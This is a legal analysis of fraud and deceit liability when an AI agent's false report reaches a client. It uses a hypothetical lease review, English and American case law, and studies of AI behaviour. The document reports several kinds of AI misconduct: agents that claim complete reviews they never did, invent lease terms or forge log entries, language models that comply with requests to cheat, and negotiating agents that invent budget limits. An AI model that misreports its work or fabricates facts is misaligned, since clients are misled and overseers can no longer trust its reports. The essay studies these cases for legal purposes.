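| B: partner suspected and chose not to look | Deceit, if the suspicion was specific | Deceit, if the suspicion was specific or the firm implied that people had read every lease |
| C: firm believed the agent and checked nothing | No deceit if the belief was real | Deceit if the firm implied that people had read every lease |
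| D: firm checked a sample of 20 | No deceit | Probably none if the firm described the sampling; otherwise the client may struggle to show that it mattered |

An honest description of the process is therefore a strong protection against a fraud claim, and it takes only one sentence. According to Slaughter and May, the UKJT thinks a person who passes on information as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. This would not help the partner in variant A. Labelling terms as AI output while knowing they are invented is a half-truth, because the client will assume the firm has no particular reason to distrust them.

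### Whether unchecked reliance is reckless

The UKJT's Legal Statement accepts that a person can be liable in deceit for what an AI system says, but the requirements are strict. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the developer or user must have intended the AI to produce the false output, or been reckless about its truth, and must also have intended someone to believe it.

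This formula was clearly designed for chatbots that talk directly to customers, where no human reads each answer before it goes out. It fits the lease review less well. In variant A, nobody intended the agent to invent anything, and the partner learned of the inventions only afterwards. The partner is still liable because they adopted the review's statements as their own by sending it out. The alternative wording in Slaughter and May's summary requires a person to have sufficient knowledge of the "parameters" of what the AI will say. This is more useful for agents that report to clients directly, because a deployer may know that its agent ends every report with a claim of full coverage, even if it never sees a particular report.

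The harder question in variant C is what counts as recklessness. Many people who use agents know that agents make things up. If the partner knew this and passed on the agent's work without checking any of it, was the partner careless about the truth in Lord Herschell's sense?

There is a respectable argument that the partner was. Warnings are now so common that few professionals can claim not to have seen one. In October 2025, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) told judges that wrong answers from AI tools "are not infrequent". The High Court warned in the *Ayinde* case that free chatbots give plausible answers that may be entirely wrong. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) quotes that warning in its account of a later case, where the user ignored a warning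 from the AI tool itself.

Lord Herschell's opinion also offers some support, because he accepted that people commit fraud if they assert something while conscious that they do not know whether it is true. A partner who knows that the agent often claims to have read files it never opened, and who has no other source of information, arguably does not know whether it read these files. In the OverclaimBench tests, false claims of a complete review outnumbered the reviews that were complete. Someone who knew this, and thought it applied to the current job, could hardly say they believed the agent.

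The opposing argument is that people can believe a source they know to be fallible. Partners rely on trainees, and surveyors rely on maps, knowing that both are sometimes wrong. Knowing that agents make errors is different from doubting a particular report, especially one that looks competent and cites clause numbers. OverclaimBench warns against applying its rates to other work, and a partner whose own agent has performed well for a year has better evidence than a benchmark. If general awareness of errors were enough for deceit, almost every unchecked use of AI that went wrong would be fraud, and the distinction that *Derry v Peek* drew between fraud and carelessness would disappear.

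Under current English law, the second argument is probably better. A partner who knows that agents often overclaim and checks nothing is careless, perhaps grossly careless, but that does not show that the partner did not believe the review. Knowledge more specific to the job could show it. The same agent may have invented terms in work for the firm a month earlier, or the software may have displayed a warning that 70 files had failed to open. A partner who had seen either, and still had the review sent out unread, would find it much harder to persuade a judge that they believed it.

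The answer could be different in some American states. The Nebraska court said in *Nielsen* that a plaintiff may recover if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could not have honestly believed the statement. Taken literally, that test would let a jury find fraud in variant C without deciding what the partner actually thought. Section 526 also makes belief less important, because a firm that presents unchecked output as settled fact may imply more confidence, or a better basis, than it knows it has.

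### Vague instructions

So far the partner has been someone who receives false work without wanting it. But some people would like a false result and would rather not ask for one. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments in four main studies to test whether handing a task to a machine makes it easier to get a false result without asking.

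In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and were paid according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report them, instructed in one of three ways. Some participants wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each roll. Others chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from. The rest set a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

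| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through example data | about 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar. The less explicit the request had to be, the more people asked the machine to cheat. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to a lower moral burden, because a person who sets a goal can avoid telling the machine, or themselves, exactly how to cheat.

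The dial figure needs some caution because moving the dial even one notch from full accuracy towards profit counted as at least partial cheating. The stakes were also small, at most 60 cents. However, the result held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, and participants could always choose an honest setting.

The third study is closer to office work, because its 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as people do with today's agents. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, much like the people who wrote explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans, but the machines complied far more often. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. About half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to comply. In a fourth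 study, participants could under-report income to reduce a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The machines complied with about 60% of requests for full cheating, still well above the human rate. These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

These experiments are a reason not to treat the absence of an instruction to lie as proof of honesty in a deceit claim. A partner who types "I need a clean report on all 200 leases by five, no gaps" may want hard work or may want the gaps to disappear. If the agent then delivers a perfect report in nine minutes, the partner's failure to question it is better evidence of what the partner wanted than the prompt is. But the experiments concern people with something to gain from a false result, so they are weak evidence about the partner in variant C, who wanted a true review and got a false one.

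### Proving what someone knew

The client has to prove the partner's state of mind from evidence that the firm mostly controls. In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell said that judges test a witness's account of their own belief rather than accept it "blindfold". They consider whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge and means of finding out more would have been likely to believe the statement. It helped the directors in that case that a general reporting to the Board of Trade had made the same mistake about the company's powers.

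Work with agents can leave a detailed trail. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, since a conversation in a corridor leaves none. In the lease review, the most useful records would be these:

- **Prompts.** "If a lease is missing, fill in typical terms" would be close to a confession. "Mark any lease you cannot open" would support the partner's honesty.
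- **The agent's log.** This shows that the agent opened only 130 leases. It proves the statement false, but says nothing about the partner's mind unless the partner looked at it, so the client also needs the record of who opened the log and when.
- **Warnings.** These include error messages, the developer's documentation, staff training and complaints about earlier jobs.
- **Internal messages.** An associate's "did it really read the scanned ones?" followed by a partner's "let's not open that up" would turn variant C into variant B.
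- **Times and bills.** If the partner received the review at 4.50 and sent it out at 4.52, nobody checked 200 leases in between.

*How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that criminal investigators will look for much the same material, including prompts that ask for an outcome, such as "produce a positive investor update". It also points out that employees who have attended a course on the limits of AI will find it harder to say they thought its output needed no checking. A firm that avoided training its staff for that reason would be creating evidence of deliberate blindness.

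Several rules make the evidence harder to use. In England, barristers may not allege fraud without reasonably credible material to support it, so a client may need the agent's log before it can plead deceit. US federal courts require a plaintiff to describe the circumstances of a fraud in detail, but allow a general allegation of what the defendant knew. English courts decide fraud claims on the balance of probabilities, but judges tend to start from the view that professionals seldom commit fraud.

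Legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers out of court, may protect some prompts, but careless use of AI may forfeit it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Civil Procedure Guidance on AI and “Fake Authorities”* (2026) describes commentary by the White Book Service, which publishes a guide to civil procedure, on two cases in which uploading material to a public AI tool could have ended the material's privilege. A partner who pasted a lawyer's worried email into a public chatbot might therefore have to show it to the client's lawyers.

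Agents also sometimes forge log entries. A forged entry such as "all 200 leases verified" could support the partner's claim to have been deceived along with the client, but the partner would still have to show that they read it before sending out the review.

### Fraud offences and failure to prevent fraud

A prosecutor would start with the English offence of fraud by false representation, in section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006. The defendant must have dishonestly made an untrue or misleading statement, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. The defendant must also have known that the statement "is, or might be," untrue or misleading.

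The words "might be" require less knowledge than deceit does. A partner in variant C who knew that agents invent things arguably knew that the review might be untrue, even if the partner believed it was probably right. The separate requirement of dishonesty protects the partner. Under *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), a court first establishes what the defendant actually knew or believed, then decides whether ordinary decent people would regard the conduct as dishonest. They would probably call an unchecked review sloppy rather than dishonest. They might be less forgiving if the partner had recognised a real risk in this particular review and still charged the client £40,000 for it.

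The firm itself may also be charged with failure to prevent fraud, an offence created by the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 and in force since September 2025. As WilmerHale explains, a large organisation commits the offence if an "associated person", such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, commits a listed fraud intending to benefit the organisation. Prosecutors must prove the underlying fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but they need not charge the person who committed it or show that senior managers knew about it. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three tests: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees.

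An AI agent almost certainly cannot be the associated person. The Act uses "agent" in its ordinary legal sense, and software that is not a legal person cannot commit the offence that the organisation must have failed to prevent. Prosecutors would therefore need a dishonest human. In variant A they have one, and the partner's wish to keep the firm's fee would count as an intention to benefit the firm. Variant B is also a strong case. In variants C and D, the firm is not liable under this offence unless someone involved was dishonest, however poor its controls were.

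WilmerHale gives an example between the clear cases. A company's AI system drafts a stock market announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. The finance director knows the contract is unsigned but expects it to go through, wants the share price to rise, and thinks any error could later be passed off as a system failure. The lawyers think it would be largely irrelevant that the AI introduced the error, because the director knew the facts and the company published the statement as its own.

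The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. For a firm that delivers AI-assisted work, these might include requiring a named person to compare a sample with the originals, keeping prompts and drafts, and testing the controls against realistic failures. In the *Nature* experiments, the most effective way to stop the models from cheating was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity did much less. A firm could easily add a standing ban on inventing lease terms to its prompts. This would not remove the problem, but a firm that had not done it would find the omission hard to explain to a jury.

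### False claims to the United States government

If the client is the American government, the main civil fraud statute is the False Claims Act, which imposes liability on anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment. A contractor that billed a federal agency for reviewing 200 leases, when its agent had opened 130, would have presented a false claim. The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, reckless disregard of the truth and deliberate ignorance, of which Variant B is a clear example. It does not require a specific intent to defraud.

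In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a defendant's own beliefs about the accuracy of its claims count when deciding whether it acted knowingly under the False Claims Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement* (2023) explains. Whistleblowers alleged that pharmacies had overstated their usual prices to government health programmes. The Court disagreed with the Seventh Circuit, which had excused the pharmacies because their reading of an ambiguous pricing rule was objectively reasonable, whatever they had believed at the time. According to The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d Economic Harm*, the Court said that the Act's definition of "knowingly" largely tracks the traditional requirement for fraud, and cited section 526 of the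 Restatement (Second) of Torts.

A contractor that doubted its agent's report therefore cannot defend itself by showing afterwards that a reasonable firm might have trusted the report. It is less certain whether a contractor that had no doubts is liable. The Court described recklessness as submitting a claim while conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false, which would not cover a firm that never thought about the risk. But the Court left open whether ignoring a risk so obvious that anyone should have seen it is also enough. Because there have been so many public warnings about AI, that question could decide a case like variant C.

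A liable contractor normally pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so an engineer who has read the agent's log has a strong reason to come forward.

### What intent is worth in money

A client that proves deceit can recover losses it could not recover for carelessness. In the lease review, the difference is the £500,000 the client lost when the market fell.

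If the firm was merely negligent, the client recovers at most £400,000. In *South Australia Asset Management v York Montague* (1996), the House of Lords held that a professional who carelessly supplies information for someone else's decision is responsible only for the consequences of the information being wrong. The wrong lease terms made the property look £400,000 more valuable than it was, but the market would have fallen even if every term in the review had been correct.

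Damages for deceit can include losses that nobody could have foreseen. In *Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), a firm of share dealers bought a large holding in the electronics company Ferranti after a broker lied to it about rival bids. The lie had raised the price only slightly, but Ferranti then turned out to be the victim of an unrelated fraud, and its shares collapsed. The Court of Appeal awarded about £1.2 million, based on the market price on the day of the purchase. The House of Lords raised this to more than £10 million, holding that a person who lies to bring about a transaction must pay for all the loss that flows directly from it, foreseeable or not. Lord Steyn justified this rule partly as a deterrent and partly because the fraudster, rather than the victim, should bear the risk of misfortune.

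On this basis, the lease client could recover £900,000 in variant A, the difference between the £5.0m it paid and the £4.1m it has left. It would have to show that the lie kept it in the property while the market fell, either because it had not yet discovered the truth or because it could not reasonably sell. If it found out when the property was worth £4.5m but turned down a buyer at that price, hoping the market would rise, a court would probably award £500,000 and attribute the other £400,000 to the client's own decision to hold on.

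Two further rules in England can make a firm pay more for deceit than for negligence. A court can reduce damages for negligence if the client was also careless, for example by ignoring a lease summary that made no sense. The House of Lords ruled in 2002 that damages for deceit cannot be reduced this way. The firm's £200,000 cap would also not normally limit its liability for its own fraud. The same false review could therefore cost the firm £200,000 if the partner was careless and £900,000 if the partner knew it was false.

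American law is less likely to compensate the client for the market fall. Section 548A of the Restatement limits recovery, even for fraud, to losses that might reasonably be expected to result from relying on the statement, and a general decline in property prices has nothing to do with the terms of the leases. The American client would probably recover the £400,000 overpayment but not the other £500,000. It could also ask for punitive damages, and the partner's motive would matter to that claim.

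A client that proves fraud can win a larger award but collect less money. Professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients when a firm makes mistakes, commonly excludes the insured's own dishonesty, though many policies still cover partners who knew nothing about it. A client that proves fraud against a small firm may therefore win £900,000 that the insurer won't cover and the firm can't pay. For this reason, the client's lawyers would usually plead negligence and breach of contract alongside deceit.

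## Whether the agent's statements and aims count as the company's

In the lease review, a partner sent out the agent's work, so a court could ask what the partner believed. Some businesses have no such person. Suppose the agent instead posts its review to an online client portal before anyone at the firm has opened it. To win in deceit, the client must show both that "I read all 200 leases" was the firm's statement and that the firm was dishonest in making it. A court could find that the firm made the false statement but was not dishonest, which may be enough for a negligence claim but is not enough for fraud.

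### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known decision on whether a chatbot's statements count as the company's arose from a dispute over a small refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid about C$1,630 for flights there and back and claimed the reduction within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

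In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It gave no reason, and the argument would be weak even for human staff, since an airline is responsible for what its call centre tells customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

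The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also said its fare terms protected it, but never produced them. Moffatt received C$650.88, the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement fare, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

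The decision has little formal weight. Hedley (2024) told fellow academics in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that it was a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small step beyond earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. It may not go beyond them at all, because the tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada could have scripted the answer. Still, the reasoning does not depend on whether the answer was scripted, since a customer usually cannot tell. Because the claim was for negligence, the tribunal did not need to ask whether anyone at the airline knew the answer was wrong.

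### Holding out, adopting and passing on

Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that no English authority settles whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person. The taskforce expects the answer to depend on how the business presents the output.

According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UKJT thinks a business may represent that the facilities on its website, including chatbots, have its authority. A court would then probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own, as in *Moffatt*. In its January draft, the UKJT was more hesitant about autonomous systems. HSF Kramer explains that it was most confident about treating a tool's statements as the business's own where the outputs are fixed in advance or the business presents the tool as its authorised representative. For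 an autonomous tool, it thought a better comparison might be with a person who passes on information from somebody else.

A business may also adopt a statement, as the partner does by putting the agent's findings into a report under the firm's name. It then doesn't matter who or what wrote the statement. A business that passes on AI output without vouching for it probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. But the draft noted that courts have sometimes, usually to correct a particular injustice, held people liable for passing on a statement they knew or should have known was false.

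The firm in the lease review could deliver the same text in any of these ways:

| How the review reaches the client | Whose statement it probably is |
|---|---|
| In a report under the firm's name | The firm's, because it adopted the findings |
| On the firm's portal, from an agent introduced as "your review team" | The firm's, because it held the agent out as speaking for it |
| In a file marked "unverified output of an AI tool" | Not the firm's, unless the firm knew of a problem or gave some other assurance |

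The label in the last row would be hard to reconcile with the firm's fee. A client that pays £40,000 for a review expects the firm to take responsibility for it, and a court would interpret one line of small print in light of everything else the firm had said.

A negligence claim can avoid awkward questions about the agent's state of mind, whichever way the review arrives. The UKJT suggests looking for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in the output. A claimant in deceit cannot rely on those decisions instead, because the dishonest state of mind must concern the false statement.

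### The argument that nobody committed fraud

*The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) warned that the law has long defined corporate misconduct through the misconduct of employees, so companies could become increasingly immune from liability as software replaces the employees. Applied to fraud, the argument has four steps:

1. Fraud requires somebody who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.
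2. An AI agent has no state of mind that the law recognises.
3. No human involved had the guilty state of mind.
4. Therefore nobody committed fraud.

Step 1 is correct for deceit, but it doesn't settle which statement was false. Even if nobody at the firm knew the rents were invented, the firm may have lied about who read the leases.

Step 2 is also correct under current law, but it concerns who can be liable, not how the software works. A judge could accept that the agent had, in some practical sense, registered that 70 leases were unopened, and still find that no person knew it.

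Step 3 is the weakest. Questioning only the person who signed the report is not enough to establish it, because somebody else may have written a prompt demanding a review with no gaps, or switched off the warning about unopened files. The step is false in variants A and B but may well be true in C and D. If it is true, the conclusion follows, although the client can still sue for negligence or breach of contract.

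Suppose a junior associate had done what the agent did in variant C, skipping 70 leases, inventing their terms and telling an honest partner that the review was complete, knowing it would go to the client. The associate would have committed deceit, and the firm would be vicariously liable for it. In England, the client could claim the full £900,000, because a general cap on liability would probably not cover an employee's fraud. If an agent does the same thing and everyone at the firm believes the agent, the cap limits the client's claim to £200,000, so the firm owes up to £700,000 less.

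### Why software is not an employee or a legal agent

Under current law, vicarious liability cannot close that gap. An English court holds a defendant vicariously liable only if another person committed a wrong, the defendant employed that person or had a similar relationship with them, and the wrong was closely enough connected with the job. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that AI does not meet the first requirement because software is not a legal person. It cannot commit a tort, so there is no liability to pass to the employer.

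If a human employee misuses the agent, however, Whittaker notes that the employer is liable just as it would be if the employee had misused any other tool. He adds that some duties cannot be delegated. A hospital trust that owes such a duty to its patients cannot escape liability by blaming an outside developer for a defect in an AI tool. The trust is liable for breaching its own duty, so its liability does not depend on wrongdoing by the software. But this rule covers only a few kinds of relationship, and a court would not readily extend it to an ordinary commercial review.

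The law of agency also presupposes two people. In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Agency defines the relationship as one in which both people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A legal agent owes loyalty to the principal and can be sued for betraying it. In an official comment, the American Law Institute classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly. On that view, the lease agent's false report is easily the firm's statement, just as a letter from its printer would be. But the agent, like the printer, has no knowledge to pass on to the firm.

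American statutes on electronic contracts use the term "electronic agent" and let a program bind a business to a contract that no human has seen. They can do this because contract law mostly depends on outward signs of agreement, and the business shows whatever intention is needed when it decides to let the program trade. But a business that decides to let a program write reports doesn't thereby know that a particular report is false.

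### Ascribing intent, or asking what was reasonable

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) object to savings like the firm's £700,000. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they argue that people should not generally get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. They accept that current AI has no intentions in the human sense, and propose two responses. The law could ascribe intention to the program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or, where a rule requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, liability could depend on whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

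Ayres and Balkin base their justification on why the law considers actual states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant had some awareness that the messages were threatening, because people unsure of the legal limit might otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to programs, which have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

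The two proposals would lead to different results in the lease review. False claims of complete review are a foreseeable result of giving an agent a long, tedious job. If the law presumed that the agent intended to mislead, and treated that intention as the firm's, the firm would be liable for fraud in both variant C and variant D, and its random sample in variant D would be no defence. If the court instead asked whether the firm behaved reasonably, the firm would probably be liable in variant C but might not be in variant D.

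Ayres and Balkin rely on reasonableness in their worked examples, which cover defamation and copyright. If a language model invents crimes that somebody never committed, they would compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than to a reckless journalist. They also expect people who publish a model's output to take reasonable steps to verify it.

Their argument is persuasive for negligence liability but much less so for calling the result fraud. The threat of liability can still intimidate the partner who uses the program, even if it cannot intimidate the program itself. A finding of fraud can remove the firm's liability cap and insurance and end the partner's career, so the reasons for requiring real dishonesty still apply to the people who would bear the judgment. A reasonableness test for deceit would also restore the standard that the House of Lords rejected in *Derry v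 Peek*. An English trial judge could not adopt it unless Parliament or the Supreme Court changed the law.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law has never treated intent as simply a description of what goes on in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia landowner who said he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm had to go through with the sale because his conduct had looked serious. Criminal courts infer intent from behaviour, and they convict companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court should ask whether treating an AI's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the rule it is applying. The same conduct could therefore count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

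They do not want AI to become a legal person. They distinguish the status of an AI system from the attribution of its conduct, and would attribute the conduct to the humans and companies behind it. To decide when to treat it as intentional, they propose five factors, which apply to the lease agent roughly as follows:

| Factor | The lease agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Strong: the firm set the task, and the agent chose which leases to open and what to write |
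| Persistence towards a goal | Unclear: it produced a finished-looking review but gave up on the reading |
| Inducement of reliance | Strong if its design makes reports look authoritative, for instance by citing clause numbers |
| Opacity | Mixed: the log shows which files it opened but not why it claimed to have read the rest |
| Deployment context | Moderate: a costly purchase, but a business client and no vulnerable users |

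These factors help decide whether the firm should answer for what the agent does. They are less helpful for establishing deceit, because none of them concerns whether the agent had any reason to think its statement was false. The agent that honestly added up half a sales table could score as highly on them as one that invented the rents.

Gervais and Nay support the persistence factor with an experiment. In each of 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the software environment kept failing. Packages were missing, permissions were wrong, a network port was already in use, or a configuration file became corrupted halfway through. The agent almost never repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, often referring to what had gone wrong before, and it never switched to a different goal. It succeeded most often when all four failures were active,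 apparently because small repairs didn't help and it had to start over with a different approach, such as another programming language. Gervais and Nay point out that courts treat this kind of persistence in a human defendant as evidence of purpose.

The trials are decent evidence that the agent's behaviour was directed at a goal, but they do not show that it intended to deceive. When the agent gave up, it acknowledged the obstacles, so it was honest on the point that matters most for fraud. Persistence is also weaker evidence of intention in software than in people. Judges infer purpose from a burglar who tries three windows because they already know that people have purposes, but a chess program also changes its plan when blocked. The experiment had no human comparison group, and the coding agent Claude Code designed, ran and first evaluated it with minimal human steering. Gervais and Nay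 offer Claude Code's role as further evidence of autonomy, but it also gives a court reason to want the experiment repeated.

In a second experiment, the agents' behaviour was closer to fraud. Two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions, one trying to cut the cost and the other to raise revenue. Although nobody had told them to bluff, they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions. Unlike anything in the server trials, these false statements conflicted with the information the agents had been given. But no human was deceived, and experienced negotiators expect some bluffing about budgets.

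The negotiation results are more informative about the businesses that use such agents. Gervais and Nay argue that a deployer who knows that agents invent facts when it helps them cannot plausibly claim to be surprised when it happens again. They would look for recklessness in the decision to deploy the agent without safeguards. They use recklessness in the American criminal sense of consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This is broader than recklessness in the English law of deceit.

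They also think existing agency law, including *respondeat superior*, the American name for an employer's vicarious liability, can attribute an agent's misrepresentations to its deployer. The Institute's comment on computer programs is a serious obstacle to this in the United States, and in England the UKJT rejects vicarious liability for an AI's acts outright. Their proposal is therefore better read as an argument for extending those doctrines than as a description of them.

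### Reading intent from a company's systems

A claimant can also look for intent in the company itself. Under the traditional English approach, a company has the state of mind of the senior people who direct it. In *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant proposes instead that a company's state of mind shows in its systems, policies and practices, which she calls "systems intentionality". Suppose the lease firm's report template prints "all leases reviewed" whatever the agent's log contains. On Bant's approach, a court could find that the firm intends to make that claim in every report, even if nobody there thought about this client.

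Her model has had some success in the High Court of Australia, in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). The company ran Captain Cook College, which sold online courses that students paid for with government loans. It knew that its recruiters, who were human agents, sometimes used misconduct to enrol people, and that some students were unsuitable or did not realise they had enrolled. In September 2015 it removed two safeguards to reverse a fall in its market share. One was a practice of withdrawing students before they became liable for the debt if the college could not contact them. Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct* gives the revenue at issue as about A$54 million.

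The college argued that increasing the risk of misconduct could not be unconscionable unless it intended the misconduct. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot called this wrong in principle. They accepted that wanting recruiters to cheat is really different from wanting more revenue from a business in which recruiters cheat. But the college had taken advantage of the students whom the misconduct brought in. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* emphasises that the court reached this result without evidence that the decision makers wanted the students to suffer.

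Two of the other judges on the seven-member court, Gordon and Edelman, went further and cited systems intentionality in their separate reasons. In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (2024), Bant describes their reasoning as a more general theory of corporate intention that could apply across civil and criminal law, but she is interpreting judgments that cite her. The case also concerned a statute on unconscionable conduct, which a company can breach without being dishonest, so it does not establish that a company can commit deceit through its systems alone.

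Australian law sets a stricter test for holding the individuals involved liable. Gageler and Jagot recounted that in *Yorke v Lucas* (1985), a man who passed on false turnover figures for a business was not liable as an accessory to misleading conduct, because he did not know they were false. A partner who forwards an agent's false report, honestly believing it to be true, would have a similar defence to accessory liability, even if the firm's systems were strong evidence against the firm.

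In the lease review, Bant's model would be most useful against a firm that behaved like the college. If the firm learned that its agent often claimed to have read unopened files, and then abolished its spot checks to save money, a judge could reasonably conclude that it had chosen to sell false assurances. The firm in variant C never had a check, which looks more like carelessness. The firm in variant D had a system for catching errors, which is evidence that it wanted the review to be true. The danger of the model is that almost any bad system could be described as intended to produce its bad results. Requiring proof that the company knew what the system was producing and carried on would limit that danger.

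### The programmer's knowledge

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades made by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine interrupted the flow of market prices, and B2C2's program used a price its programmer had set in advance for such emergencies. It offered to sell ether for about 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software bought at that price to close out other customers' positions. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 should not profit from it.

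That defence depended on what B2C2 knew, but programs had made the contracts on both sides. The majority held that what mattered was what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. For the defence to succeed, he had to have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and to have been trying to exploit such mistakes. The court found that he was not trying to exploit them, and the trades stood. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them.

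The majority tied its approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. That approach fits a trained model badly. B2C2's programmer had typed in the figure of 10 bitcoin and could explain why. Nobody typed in the invented rents, and the developer's engineers had never heard of the 70 leases. The engineers may know that their model often overclaims, since some developers publish figures on this, without knowing that a particular report is false. If courts looked only at the programmer, they would almost never find that developers had guilty knowledge of what their models write.

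The test does suit the parts of an agent that a person has fixed in advance, such as the firm's report template or a standing instruction to fill in missing terms. It also covers the time between setting up the agent and delivering the review, so a firm that learns of a fault in that time could not rely on its earlier innocence. Mance's approach is easier to apply to trained models, because a court can ask what an honest person would have thought of 200 leases being reviewed in nine minutes. But Mance was deciding whether to undo a mistaken bargain, and in a deceit claim the answer would only be evidence of what the partner really believed.

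### Combining what different people know

In a large firm, different people often know different things. The IT team may have seen that 70 files failed to open, while the partner who signed the review saw only the finished report. The Court of Appeal dealt with a simpler version of this problem in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). The owner of a bungalow knew that it had repeatedly needed underpinning because of subsidence. His estate agent, who did not know this, told the buyers that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks appeared soon after the sale, and the buyers sued for fraud.

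The buyers lost because the agent had spoken honestly, and the owner, who knew about the subsidence, had neither authorised the statement nor known that the agent would make it. The trial judge, Devlin, had said that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. The buyers would have won if the owner had deliberately hidden the subsidence from the agent so that he would reassure them.

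Under this rule, the IT team's knowledge and the partner's signature do not together amount to deceit. The rule does not help the firm with the dishonest associate described earlier, because the associate has the whole guilty mind and uses the honest partner to deliver the lie. It may also give less protection when the agent reports directly to the client through a portal. If a manager knows that 70 files failed to open and that the agent ends every report by claiming full coverage, but lets the report go out, a court would probably treat the claim as the manager's own lie. The manager has only a tool between himself and the client, whereas the bungalow owner dealt with the buyers through an honest human.

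American courts have sometimes been more willing to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees together knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals, which the bank had failed to report. But in *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, another appeals court looked for the guilty state of mind in the individuals who made or approved the false statement. Combining employees' knowledge is therefore much less likely to prove fraud than to prove that a company knew of a reporting duty.

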